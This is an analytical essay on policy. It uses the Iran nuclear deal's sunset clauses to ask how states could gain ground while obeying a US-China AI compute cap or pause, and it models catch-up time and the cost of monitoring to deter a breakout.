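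The last reply compared the deal with the alternative of no long-term limits. Iran had none in 2015, when it was two to three months from breakout. If the deal lengthened this to a year and let it fall back to a few months by 2031, Iran's opponents would end up roughly where they had started, after more than a decade in a better position. Netanyahu rejected the comparison. MPR News' *Netanyahu blasts 'a very bad deal' with Iran in speech to Congress* (2015) quotes him as saying that the alternative to a bad deal was "a much better deal". He wanted the restrictions to last until Iran changed its behaviour in the region, rather than expire on a fixed date.

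As with SALT I, whether the Iran deal was a good one depends on what would have happened without it. The sunset clauses gave away something valuable if Iran would have accepted indefinite limits under more pressure, but they were a necessary concession if it would otherwise have kept installing centrifuges. Obama pointed out that Netanyahu had predicted similar dangers from the 2013 interim deal, which even some Israeli officials later acknowledged had held back Iran's programme, according to American Rhetoric. That is a fair criticism of Netanyahu's forecasting, but a short freeze can't show what happens when long limits expire.

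### Why the record doesn't settle it

Iran kept to the central limits for as long as the United States stayed in the deal. In its regular reports up to May 2018, the IAEA found no enrichment above 3.67%, no enriched uranium stockpile above 300 kg, and no more IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz than the deal permitted. Iran slightly exceeded the agreed figure for heavy water, a reactor material, twice in 2016, and corrected this both times. Three months before President Trump withdrew, his own director of national intelligence also publicly assessed that Iran was complying, as Acton (2026) recalls in *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past*.

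Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, 28 months after it took effect. Iran was not due to start building advanced centrifuges in quantity until January 2024, and the main limits on enrichment had between seven and a half and thirteen years left, so nobody saw the period that worried the critics. Early compliance is also poor evidence about later behaviour, because a government that had given up on the bomb and one that was waiting for the limits to end would both have obeyed the rules in 2017.

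New America's *When Force Replaces Frameworks* (2026) recounts that Iran began exceeding its enrichment limits in 2019, after the American withdrawal, and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021. Uranium at 60% is much closer to bomb material than it sounds, because most of the enrichment work lies in the early stages. Starting from 60%, and leaving the waste enriched to 20% to save time, Iran would need only about 60 SWU for a bomb, which the 5,060 old centrifuges could supply in five days. Colin Kahl, then a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in February 2023 that breakout time had fallen from about 12 months in 2018 to about 12 days.

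The deal's defenders see this as proof of what it had prevented. The programme's quick growth once the limits were gone is good evidence that they had been restraining it. But Iran expanded its programme after the United States had left the deal and reimposed sanctions. It might have behaved differently if there had never been a deal, or if the limits had ended on schedule while trade continued.

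Critics can point out that Iran brought advanced centrifuges into use soon after 2018, and argue that permitted research had prepared it to do so. The research may well have helped, especially with the IR-6. But the deal's annex shows that Iran was already running cascades of 164 IR-2m and 164 IR-4 centrifuges in 2015, so much of the knowledge was older than the deal. Critics had expected Iran's breakout time to become very short around 2030. Iran reached that point about seven years earlier, by openly breaching the deal rather than waiting for its limits to expire.

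### Restored sanctions, two wars and a failed memorandum

The negotiators had prepared for Iranian violations. The UN Security Council resolution endorsing the deal allowed any of the other parties to report "significant non-performance" by Iran. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used this clause in August 2025, weeks before it was due to expire, and the sanctions returned in late September, though Iran, Russia and China disputed the move's validity. Because the clause required an accusation of non-performance, it offered no remedy if Iran grew stronger while obeying the deal.

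By then Israel and the United States had attacked Iranian nuclear sites. Israel's attacks ran from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three sites on 22 June, according to the text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian outlet Tabnak. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, except one at Isfahan that Iran had only recently declared and inspectors have never seen (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). Inspectors last saw Iran's stock of more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium on 10 June 2025, according to Antena 3's *JD Vance susține că iranienii au acceptat să primească din nou inspecții*.

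The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026 and began a longer war. According to the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026), these attacks did not fundamentally change the state of the nuclear programme. But they made it harder for outsiders to assess. Every term in the breakout formula is now uncertain, because nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges work or whether Iran can reach its buried uranium.

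In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding to stop the fighting and reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil. Trump signed it at Versailles on 17 June, and it gave negotiators 60 days to settle the hardest disputes, including what would happen to Iran's uranium stockpile (Arnsdorf and DeYoung, in *Vance says Iran agrees to nuclear inspections, as under Obama deal*). Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Within days, Vice President JD Vance announced that inspectors would return, but Iran's foreign ministry said that nuclear talks hadn't begun (Outlook India's *First Breakthrough?*).

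James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, criticised the memorandum as vague. Iran promised to maintain the "current status quo" of its programme, but the text didn't define the phrase. Iran might dig out its buried uranium and call this an environmental clean-up, which Washington would consider a violation. Acton traced the failure of two earlier deals to similar gaps. One, from 2003, collapsed in less than a year because Iran and the Europeans disagreed about whether Iran could still make centrifuge parts while enrichment was suspended. He considered the 159-page JCPOA the better model, and argued that precision helps an agreement succeed even when the terms are more permissive than one would like.

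His advice deals with a different problem from Netanyahu's. When terms are vague, the parties can't tell a permitted gain from a violation and may fight over which it is. Precise terms prevent that dispute without preventing the gain. The JCPOA's annex stated how many advanced centrifuges Iran could build each year, so opponents could at least see the gain coming a decade ahead and prepare for it. They couldn't do that if the terms were vague.

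The memorandum didn't last long enough to test either argument. The two sides soon quarreled over Hormuz and were fighting again in July, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News. In late August Trump rejected a return to the deal (Hilotin, *Trump shuts the door on Iran deal*). Talks revived somewhat in the autumn, and in early November Iran sent Washington a nuclear proposal through Qatar (The Business Times, *US, Iran edge closer to deal*).

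On 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" over inspections of the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). On 1 December, Trump said, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer" (The Korea Times, *Trump says US is not looking for an agreement with Iran*, 2026). The same day, Qatar said it was still trying to revive the talks (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026). So at the start of December, no working agreement limited Iran's enrichment.

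### The argument in a form that can be tested

The critics' argument doesn't depend on anything peculiar to Iran or to uranium. Stated generally, it has four steps:

1. The agreement permits a party, now or from a known date, to do things that improve its relative capability.
2. By doing them, the party could shorten its breakout time until others could no longer detect a breakout and respond before it succeeded. (In an AI pause, catch-up time would take the place of breakout time.)
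3. The others could not use the same years to make up the loss, for example by learning to respond faster.
4. They would therefore end up worse off than under the best alternative they could really have had, which might be a stricter agreement or none.

The critics showed that Iran could have gained by complying, but not that its opponents would have been better off without the deal. The first step is enough to show that a permitted gain exists, and in Iran's case the annex proves it. The second is plausible for the years after 2029, given the arithmetic above and Obama's own account, but it depends on how well the new centrifuges worked and how quickly the United States could have acted. The critics never established the third or the fourth. They assumed a better deal was available and gave little weight to what the United States and Israel could do with a decade of warning.

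## By what routes could a party that obeys an AI limit gain ground?

Developers improve AI models with more compute, better algorithms and better data. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argued that an agreement controlling only compute would let progress continue through the other two. A cap on the size of training runs restricts even less, because it doesn't limit how many runs a party makes, how many chips it buys or what it does with a finished model.

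The table below lists six routes by which a party could gain ground while obeying such a cap, and the party each route probably favours. The United States is currently the leader and China is the follower.

| Route | How a party gains | Probably favours |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | It gets more capability from each permitted run | Uncertain |
| More compute in use | It lets a finished model work longer, or runs more copies | Leader |
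| Larger chip stock | It can run more experiments and more models | Leader, while it has most of the chips |
| Diffusion | It copies the rival's methods or learns from the rival's models | Follower |
| Wider use | Its companies and armed forces put permitted models to work | Uncertain |
| States outside the agreement | It benefits from work that others do | Uncertain |

### How far ahead is the United States?

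Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one capabilities index. Since 2023 every model at the top of that index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Two other estimates are close to this average. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours put the gap at six and a half months in *China's AI runs on American chips*. Inc. Russia reported that in April 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, to be about eight months behind.

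In May 2026 Epoch AI also compared open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open models had been four months behind on average since January. This isn't strictly a comparison between countries, but most of the leading Chinese companies release their best models openly.

Gaps in test scores look much smaller. Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put it at 3% in October, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The October figure compares a DeepSeek model, which scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test, with Anthropic's best model,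 which scored 83.4.

Stanford reported a gap of 2.7% in April, when Bloomberg Intelligence was still measuring one several times as large, so the percentage depends heavily on the choice of test. A 3% gap can also correspond to a six-month lag if scores are rising slowly.

The estimates above, given in months, measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. *How far behind are open models?* distinguishes this backward-looking lag from a forward-looking one, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. A government considering a pause needs the forward-looking figure instead. In a model of such a pause, the economist Li Gan assumed that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a halted leader (Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*).

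The gap may also change soon. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as Washington tightens export controls and acts against copying.

### Better algorithms under the same cap

Suppose states A and B agree to train no model with more than 10²⁴ operations. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that developers used 10 to 100 times as many for the frontier models of 2025. Under the agreement, A's methods improve threefold a year and B's improve twofold.

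Researchers compare such improvements by *effective compute*, the compute that the old methods would have needed for the same result. After three years, A's largest permitted run is equivalent to 3³ = 27 times as much compute as at the start, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. B's is equivalent to 2³ = 8 times as much, or 8 × 10²⁴. A is ahead by a factor of 3.4, though neither side has broken the terms of the limit. At its own pace, B would need another 21 months to reach A's current level.

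The cap slows both sides but did not cause this ratio. Without an agreement, A would still be ahead by a factor of 3.4 if both sides' training compute had grown equally fast. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, or 69-fold over three years, and the cap removes all of that growth.

The example also assumes that B learns nothing from A. If B could adopt each of A's methods a year late, A's advantage would level off at a factor of three, or at about 1.7 if the delay were six months. So A's gain depends on how long it can keep its methods secret as well as on how good they are.

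A common estimate is that algorithmic efficiency rises threefold a year, but researchers disagree widely. The estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who analysed hundreds of language models and estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) could account for a 3,360-fold gain over the same years, or about 2.1-fold a year. They also cite Whitfill's (2025) argument that larger training runs bias the original estimate upwards, perhaps by a factor of ten in total. Correcting for this would lower the estimate to about twofold a year.

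Estimates are much higher when they measure how fast the compute needed to reach an already achieved test score falls. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives the highest figure in its title. A commenter derived 16-fold to 26-fold a year from some of the post's data. He thought even this overestimated progress in algorithms, but that threefold was too low. Estimates based on the main stage of training leave out later training and learning from other models' outputs, both of which reduce the compute needed to reach a known level.

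The next table shows how the choice of rate changes the time until a developer could do with 10²⁴ operations what now takes 10²⁶, if each rate continued under the cap.

| Fall in compute needed per year | Basis | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Ho and colleagues, after Whitfill's correction | 6.6 years |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 6.2 years |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 years |
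| 16-fold to 26-fold | LessWrong commenter's reading | 1.4 to 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | LessWrong post's title | 1.1 years |

At the slow rates, a cap keeps both parties from legally reproducing today's frontier models for years, but at the fast rates they could do so before the first review of the agreement is finished.

However, the fast rates may not apply to models better than today's. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, notes that algorithmic progress may cut the cost of existing capabilities faster than it extends the frontier. A single figure for effective compute doesn't show this difference. A follower under a cap might therefore approach existing capabilities quickly, while the leader might find it much harder to move beyond them.

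### Do new methods need large experiments?

A compute cap would also slow algorithmic progress if researchers needed large training runs to find better methods. To check whether they do, Barnett listed 36 innovations used in the main stage of training two openly documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he used the original paper to add up the operations in its experiments, where it gave enough detail, and noted how much hardware the researchers had.

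Many of the experiments were small. The researchers who introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Testing some of these nine still required many chips at once.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under various compute caps. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s, the Nvidia chip that many developers used in 2023 and 2024. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

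That conclusion may weaken with time. The operations used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take around 10²⁴ operations and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, and Barnett expects that caps at that level might slow progress. The cap in the example is also 10²⁴ operations, but it is looser because it applies to each run separately. A researcher could spend 10²⁴ operations on a hundred smaller experiments without any of them coming near the cap.

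His figures are too low in some ways and may be too high in others. Published papers leave out failed attempts and often the later tests at full scale, so the research used more compute than he counted. But researchers who are short of compute would economise, so they might need less than their predecessors used. The study also excludes closed laboratories and later stages of training, and it counts every innovation equally, whether it saved 5% of the compute or 95%.

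Gundlach and colleagues replaced a small model's modern components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Adding estimates for innovations they couldn't test still left the total factor below 100, far short of 22,000.

Experiments with models of different sizes pointed to a likely explanation. The Transformer needed about eight times less compute than the LSTM, an older design, to reach a modest accuracy, but 29 times less to reach a higher one. By extrapolation, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers reduced the compute needed for the training runs of 2023 by a factor of about 350. That switch and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of the explained efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic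 scale.

If this finding is right, some of the efficiency gains that researchers have measured came from using existing methods on ever larger training runs. Under a fixed cap, this part would stop growing. If A's methods then improved only 1.5-fold a year and B's 1.3-fold, A would be ahead by a factor of 1.5 after three years instead of 3.4. These lower rates are only an illustration, and the finding itself is a long extrapolation from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters to frontier models that may have a trillion.

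The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Transformer is most valuable in large runs, but its inventors found it using 1/25,000 of the compute that the cap in the example would allow for one run. A cap at that level would not have prevented the most important discovery in either dataset. But small experiments can mislead. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for balancing model size against data that turned out to be wrong, partly because their models were small. Scher adds that, according to practitioners, many ideas that work in small experiments do poorly in large ones. So a cap would probably slow algorithmic progress more than Barnett's count suggests, but it would not come close to stopping it.

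Which side this route favours is less clear. Gundlach and colleagues found that developers with more compute have gained more from new algorithms. An equal cap on run size removes part of that advantage, because both sides then train at the same scale. The leader could still run more experiments. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But Barnett judged that America's rivals already have enough hardware for current algorithmic research. DeepSeek itself had developed five of the 17 innovations he listed for DeepSeek-V3, although he warned that companies tend to cite their own work.

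### More compute per answer, and more chips

A training cap would leave most of a large developer's chips free for other work. The cluster of a hundred thousand chips described at the start could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, and more than 1,200 such runs in a year.

A developer could use the spare chips to let a finished model work longer on each problem. Reasoning models do this by writing out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues report that Ho and Berg (2025) estimated the shift to such models was worth a tenfold increase in training compute, about three times the advantage A built up over three years in the example. Both sides already know how to build these models, so the relative gain would go to the party that can run them on more problems. Reasoning models cost substantially more to run, and 80,000 Hours estimates that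 the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power.

Negotiators would also have trouble separating use from training. A developer can have a model attempt a problem many times and then train its successor on the best attempts. Generating those attempts may take most of the computing operations. If the agreement counted only the operations used in training, a party could stay under the cap while using many times the permitted number to improve its models.

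Chip stocks can also grow while an agreement is in force. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months even during a pause, which would multiply it by 64 in three years. If both sides' stocks grew at that rate, the ratio between them would stay the same, but a party that secretly resumed development would catch up faster with a larger stock.

US and Chinese computing power may not grow equally. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China but has only 16 times as much available today. If each country could use only its own production, the American lead would tend to grow.

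But China gets many of its chips from the United States. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but mostly they rent them in foreign data centres. The American government can expand or restrict these channels as it likes. In January 2026 it began reviewing exports of H200-class chips to China case by case instead of presuming denial, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), and in November it tightened access again. An agreement that didn't cover exports would leave this power with Washington.

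China could reduce its dependence by making better chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese hardware is still behind but catching up. Huawei's system for linking chips, for example, carries less than half as much data as Nvidia's. Better chips matter most if the agreement limits the number of chips instead of the size of runs. A party could then replace old chips with faster ones, much as SALT I let each side put better missiles in the same silos. A limit on total operations per second would prevent this gain.

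### Learning from the leader

A follower can gain from the leader's work as well as its own. It can read published research, hire the leader's engineers, study open models and work out how a rival's product achieves its results. Gan describes this with a simple equation:

follower's progress per month = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term, diffusion, closes a share δ (delta) of the gap each month. Gan measures capability on an index that is 0 when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and 1 when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower starts 0.058 below the leader. With δ at about 0.106, diffusion adds 0.0062 in the first month and the follower's own research adds 0.0014, so diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress that month.

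The 81% follows from two assumptions rather than a measurement. Gan chose the equation's values so that a follower six months behind would catch a halted leader in 12 months. Both time spans come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

The form of the equation is more informative than the percentage. Diffusion shrinks in proportion to the gap because there is less left to copy, so copying can bring a follower close to a halted leader but not past it. Treasury Secretary Bessent made a similar point in September 2026 when he said that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us" (AP, in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026)). The point holds only for a follower that does no useful research of its own.

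Bessent was referring to *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model to imitate a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions, records the answers and, where possible, the reasoning, and uses them as training data. Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls distillation adversarial when a developer does it without authorisation.

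In February 2026, Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had had 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

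The most detailed accusation came on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency, CISA. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed American models that the companies had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They described fake accounts, intermediaries that hid where requests came from, and prompts designed to draw out a model's hidden reasoning. They called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. The agencies were more cautious about Beijing's role, writing only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness".

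China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day and accused Washington of seeking an AI monopoly. It also defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers worldwide use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July, Beijing had itself accused American developers of training on Chinese models' examples (The Straits Times, *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*).

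In its reply, the ministry disputes the label more clearly than the conduct, since it defends the practice and says the United States has no grounds to complain about it. The more serious dispute is over how much distillation helps. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that it closes about half the gap between American and Chinese models, according to 80,000 Hours. Researchers also estimate that, based on computing power alone, China should be about 13 months behind, twice the lag that 80,000 Hours reports. Distillation could explain some of that difference, but so could talented engineers and published research.

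*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), a technical blog post, argues instead that distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress, though it accepts that outputs from frontier models give a new model a useful start in reasoning. The number of exchanges can't settle this, because it measures how much Chinese companies queried frontier models, not how much their own models improved. It also suits American companies and agencies to stress copying and Chinese officials to stress self-reliance.

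A crackdown on distillation could provide better evidence. If Chinese models fell further behind after losing access to the outputs of American models, that would suggest they had relied on those outputs. But Washington is also restricting rented chips at the same time, so either restriction could explain a wider gap.

A compute cap would allow a party to gain ground through distillation unless the agreement prohibited it. Distillation may well violate an American company's terms of use, but those bind the company's customers, not the Chinese state. The follower could also keep distilling during a pause, because the leader's existing models would remain on sale. American companies could stop selling them abroad, but they would lose the revenue.

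Diffusion could speed up even without distillation. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* found that the time open developers took to match the first closed model of a generation halved with each new generation. The trend covers only a few generations, and it doesn't show how much the open developers copied rather than worked out themselves.

### Wider use of permitted models

A model can add to a country's power long after its developers stop improving it. Suppose countries A and B have equally capable models when a pause begins. A's armed forces need two years to build them into logistics, planning and intelligence work, and B's need five. For the three years in between, A has an advantage that comparing the models would not reveal.

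Revenue from civilian use can also pay for later gains. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, so under an agreement American developers would have more to spend on chips and permitted research. But many companies prefer Chinese models to American ones because they cost less, The Straits Times reported. Cheap models could spread through an economy faster than slightly better expensive ones, and the country would benefit even if their developers made little money.

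Laboratories can also use permitted models for AI research. Gan assumes that better models help more with research, making it ten times as productive at the top of his index as at the bottom. A leader that entered a pause with a better model could therefore do its permitted research faster at first, though a follower could narrow the difference by copying.

There is much less evidence for this route than for algorithms or distillation. Tests compare what models can do, but a government would need to know how well each country's organisations use them. It would probably find out late, since an army has good reasons to hide how much AI has improved its planning.

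### States outside the agreement

If only the United States and China signed, every other state could keep developing frontier AI. A third country might then gain on both, as China did while the INF Treaty bound Washington and Moscow. Few outsiders could do this soon, because American companies supply most of the advanced chips and could refuse to sell them.

An outsider could more easily help one party against the other. Both governments are already building ties that might bring such help. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* describes American plans to export complete AI systems to allies. It also describes Chinese support for open-source communities abroad and for a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai.

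Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres shows how easily results can cross a border. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives holding training data. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to train a model and fly home with it. If a Chinese company did this above an agreed cap, China would probably be in breach. But if a Malaysian company independently trained the same model and published it, Chinese developers could download it without breaking a rule that covered only their own training.

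American developers could also download a model published outside the agreement, but it would help them less if they already had a better one. Such models would therefore tend to favour the follower. A close American ally that trained a model above the cap and shared it only with Washington would favour the leader. Brezhnev complained in 1974 that British and French submarines gave the United States a similar advantage.

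## How much time would an AI pause leave to answer a breakout?

During a pause, the routes above matter mainly because a rival with more chips or better methods could secretly resume development and catch up sooner. Gan estimated how this catch-up time changes while both sides obey a pause, and when they would stop paying for the monitoring that keeps the pause safe. His paper dates from November 2026, so critics have had little time to respond. Its numbers come from a scenario, not from measurements of the United States and China, but the reasoning is simple enough to check.

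### How long could a halted leader stay ahead?

Gan's equation in the last section gives a follower's progress as own research plus diffusion. Call own research *a* points a month and the gap *G*, and keep *δ* for the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at a rate of

a + δG

points a month. If own research stays constant and the gap starts at G₀, the gap after t months is

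G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt.

Suppose the gap is 100 points, diffusion closes 13.2% of the remaining gap each month, and the follower's own research closes another 3.4 points a month. The follower then catches up in 12 months. It starts out closing 16.6 points a month, which would close the gap in six months if it continued, but diffusion closes fewer points as the gap shrinks. After six months 31 points remain, and closing them takes another six. The formula gives the same answer, since u is 13.2 ÷ 3.4, or 3.9, and ln(1 + 3.9) ÷ 0.132 is 12.

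A halted leader therefore stays ahead for about twice the length of its lead if the follower relies heavily on copying. A follower that had kept pace through its own research at a steady rate would catch up in only six months.

Gan took the 12 months from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at four to eight months and China's catch-up time at about a year but gives no calculation for either figure. Gan calculated that a 12-month catch-up would require diffusion to supply 94% of the follower's progress if the lead is four months, 80% if it is six and 58% if it is eight. His six-month lead is close to the estimates given earlier. Open-weight models also trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But no leading country has ever halted, so nobody has observed how quickly a follower would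 catch up with one that did.

The leader could also slow down instead of halting. If it advances by *v* points a month, the gap approaches (v − a)/δ, so the leader keeps some lead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the scenario, matching that pace takes only about 0.85% of the leader's compute, compared with 50% at full speed, but the lead and the time to respond would eventually shrink to almost nothing.

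Slowing at the wrong moment could even raise the risk of a catastrophe, which Gan defines as a catastrophic AI failure or a loss of control over AI. In his simulations, the probability of a catastrophe is 80% when both countries race and 97% when only the leader adopts a monthly ceiling on risk. The ceiling slows the leader late, when its models are most capable, and lets an unrestrained follower catch up.

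Measures that slow the follower would lengthen catch-up time, though not by much. Halving diffusion, perhaps through better security at American laboratories, would raise catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, perhaps through chip controls, would raise it to 13.5.

### Why the time shrinks while both sides obey

The simple formula assumes that the speed of a country's own research stays constant. In the full model, that speed rises because both sides keep adding chips during the pause. Compute doubles every six months in Gan's scenario, so it quadruples each year. Four times the compute makes research only twice as fast, so the speed at which a country could do research doubles every year, even if it does no research during the pause.

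The next table shows how this affects a follower that secretly resumes at different dates. The middle columns follow from Gan's values and use his capability index.

| Months into the pause | Own research in the first month | Diffusion in the first month | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0014 | 0.0062 | 12.0 months |
| 12 | 0.0028 | 0.0062 | 8.6 months |
| 24 | 0.0056 | 0.0062 | 5.7 months |

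Diffusion stays constant because the gap stays constant. The trailing party's own research quadruples in two years, so its catch-up time falls by more than half, even though nobody has broken a term of the agreement. Chips affect catch-up time here as permitted centrifuges affected Iran's breakout time.

Since both stocks of chips grow at the same rate, each side becomes better able to surprise the other, and both can lose security without either pulling ahead. The AI Futures Project similarly warned that an international pause could build up "dry tinder", including large amounts of compute that nobody is using to improve capabilities. In Gan's scenario, a leader that restarts after 36 months takes 3.6 months to make the progress that would have taken 18 months at full speed before the pause.

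Inspectors would therefore have to detect secret programmes faster as the pause went on. Detecting one ten months after it began would be soon enough if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year in, when the follower needs only 8.6 months.

### What would it cost to deter a secret advance?

Gan next asks whether two governments would accept an agreement that leaves less and less time to answer a breakout. Each can pause or advance AI development. In his model, survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which they split equally unless one breaks out unopposed. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do.

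| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival keeps waiting | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the rival does, a country gains by advancing, yet both prefer a mutual pause to a race.

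Monitoring can change the choice. Suppose inspectors would discover a secret advance at an average rate of *m* findings a month. If they discover it within the response window, the rival restarts and both countries race. The rival has good reason to do so, since racing pays it 1.0 and waiting pays 0.6. The chance that a breakout stays hidden through a window of *w* months is e^(−mw), so a country will comply if

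2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

This requires the chance of staying hidden to be no more than 1.5 ÷ 2.2, or 68%, which means that

m ≥ 0.383 / w

With a 12-month window, inspectors need to average only 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months, to deter a breakout. At that rate they would catch 32% of breakouts in time. That is enough because a successful breakout raises the country's payoff by 0.7 compared with complying, while a failed one lowers it by 1.5.

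Each country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, so it will spend up to 1.5 on monitoring. Gan sets the cost at 27 for each unit of *m*, so each country will pay for at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056, findings a month.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Findings needed a month | Cost to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.01 |
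| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 1.80 |

The monitoring cost reaches 1.5 when the window has fallen to 6.89 months (0.383 ÷ 0.0556), which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from not racing. Before then, an agreement is possible but not assured, because both governments will advance if each expects the other to cheat.

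A breakout also has to succeed before the pause ends. In Gan's example, the pause lasts 36 months, and a breakout from month 31.8 onward could no longer succeed before the leader restarts on schedule. The dangerous period is therefore the 13 months between month 18.9, when monitoring becomes too expensive, and month 31.8. By the same arithmetic, a pause of less than about 26 months (18.9 plus 6.9) would reach the point where a breakout could no longer succeed before monitoring became too expensive. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, has a five-year pause.

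### What moves the date?

Gan recalculated the date under many other assumptions. The table gives the last month in which both countries would still accept the agreement, with one assumption changed at a time from the main example.

| Change | Last month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never acceptable |
| The leader needs one month to respond | 14.8 |
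| The leader needs two months to respond | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower does twice as much of its own research and copies less | 8.0 |
| Follower does three times as much and copies still less | 2.5 |
| Follower has the leader's compute and copies nothing | Never acceptable |
| Leader would win 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

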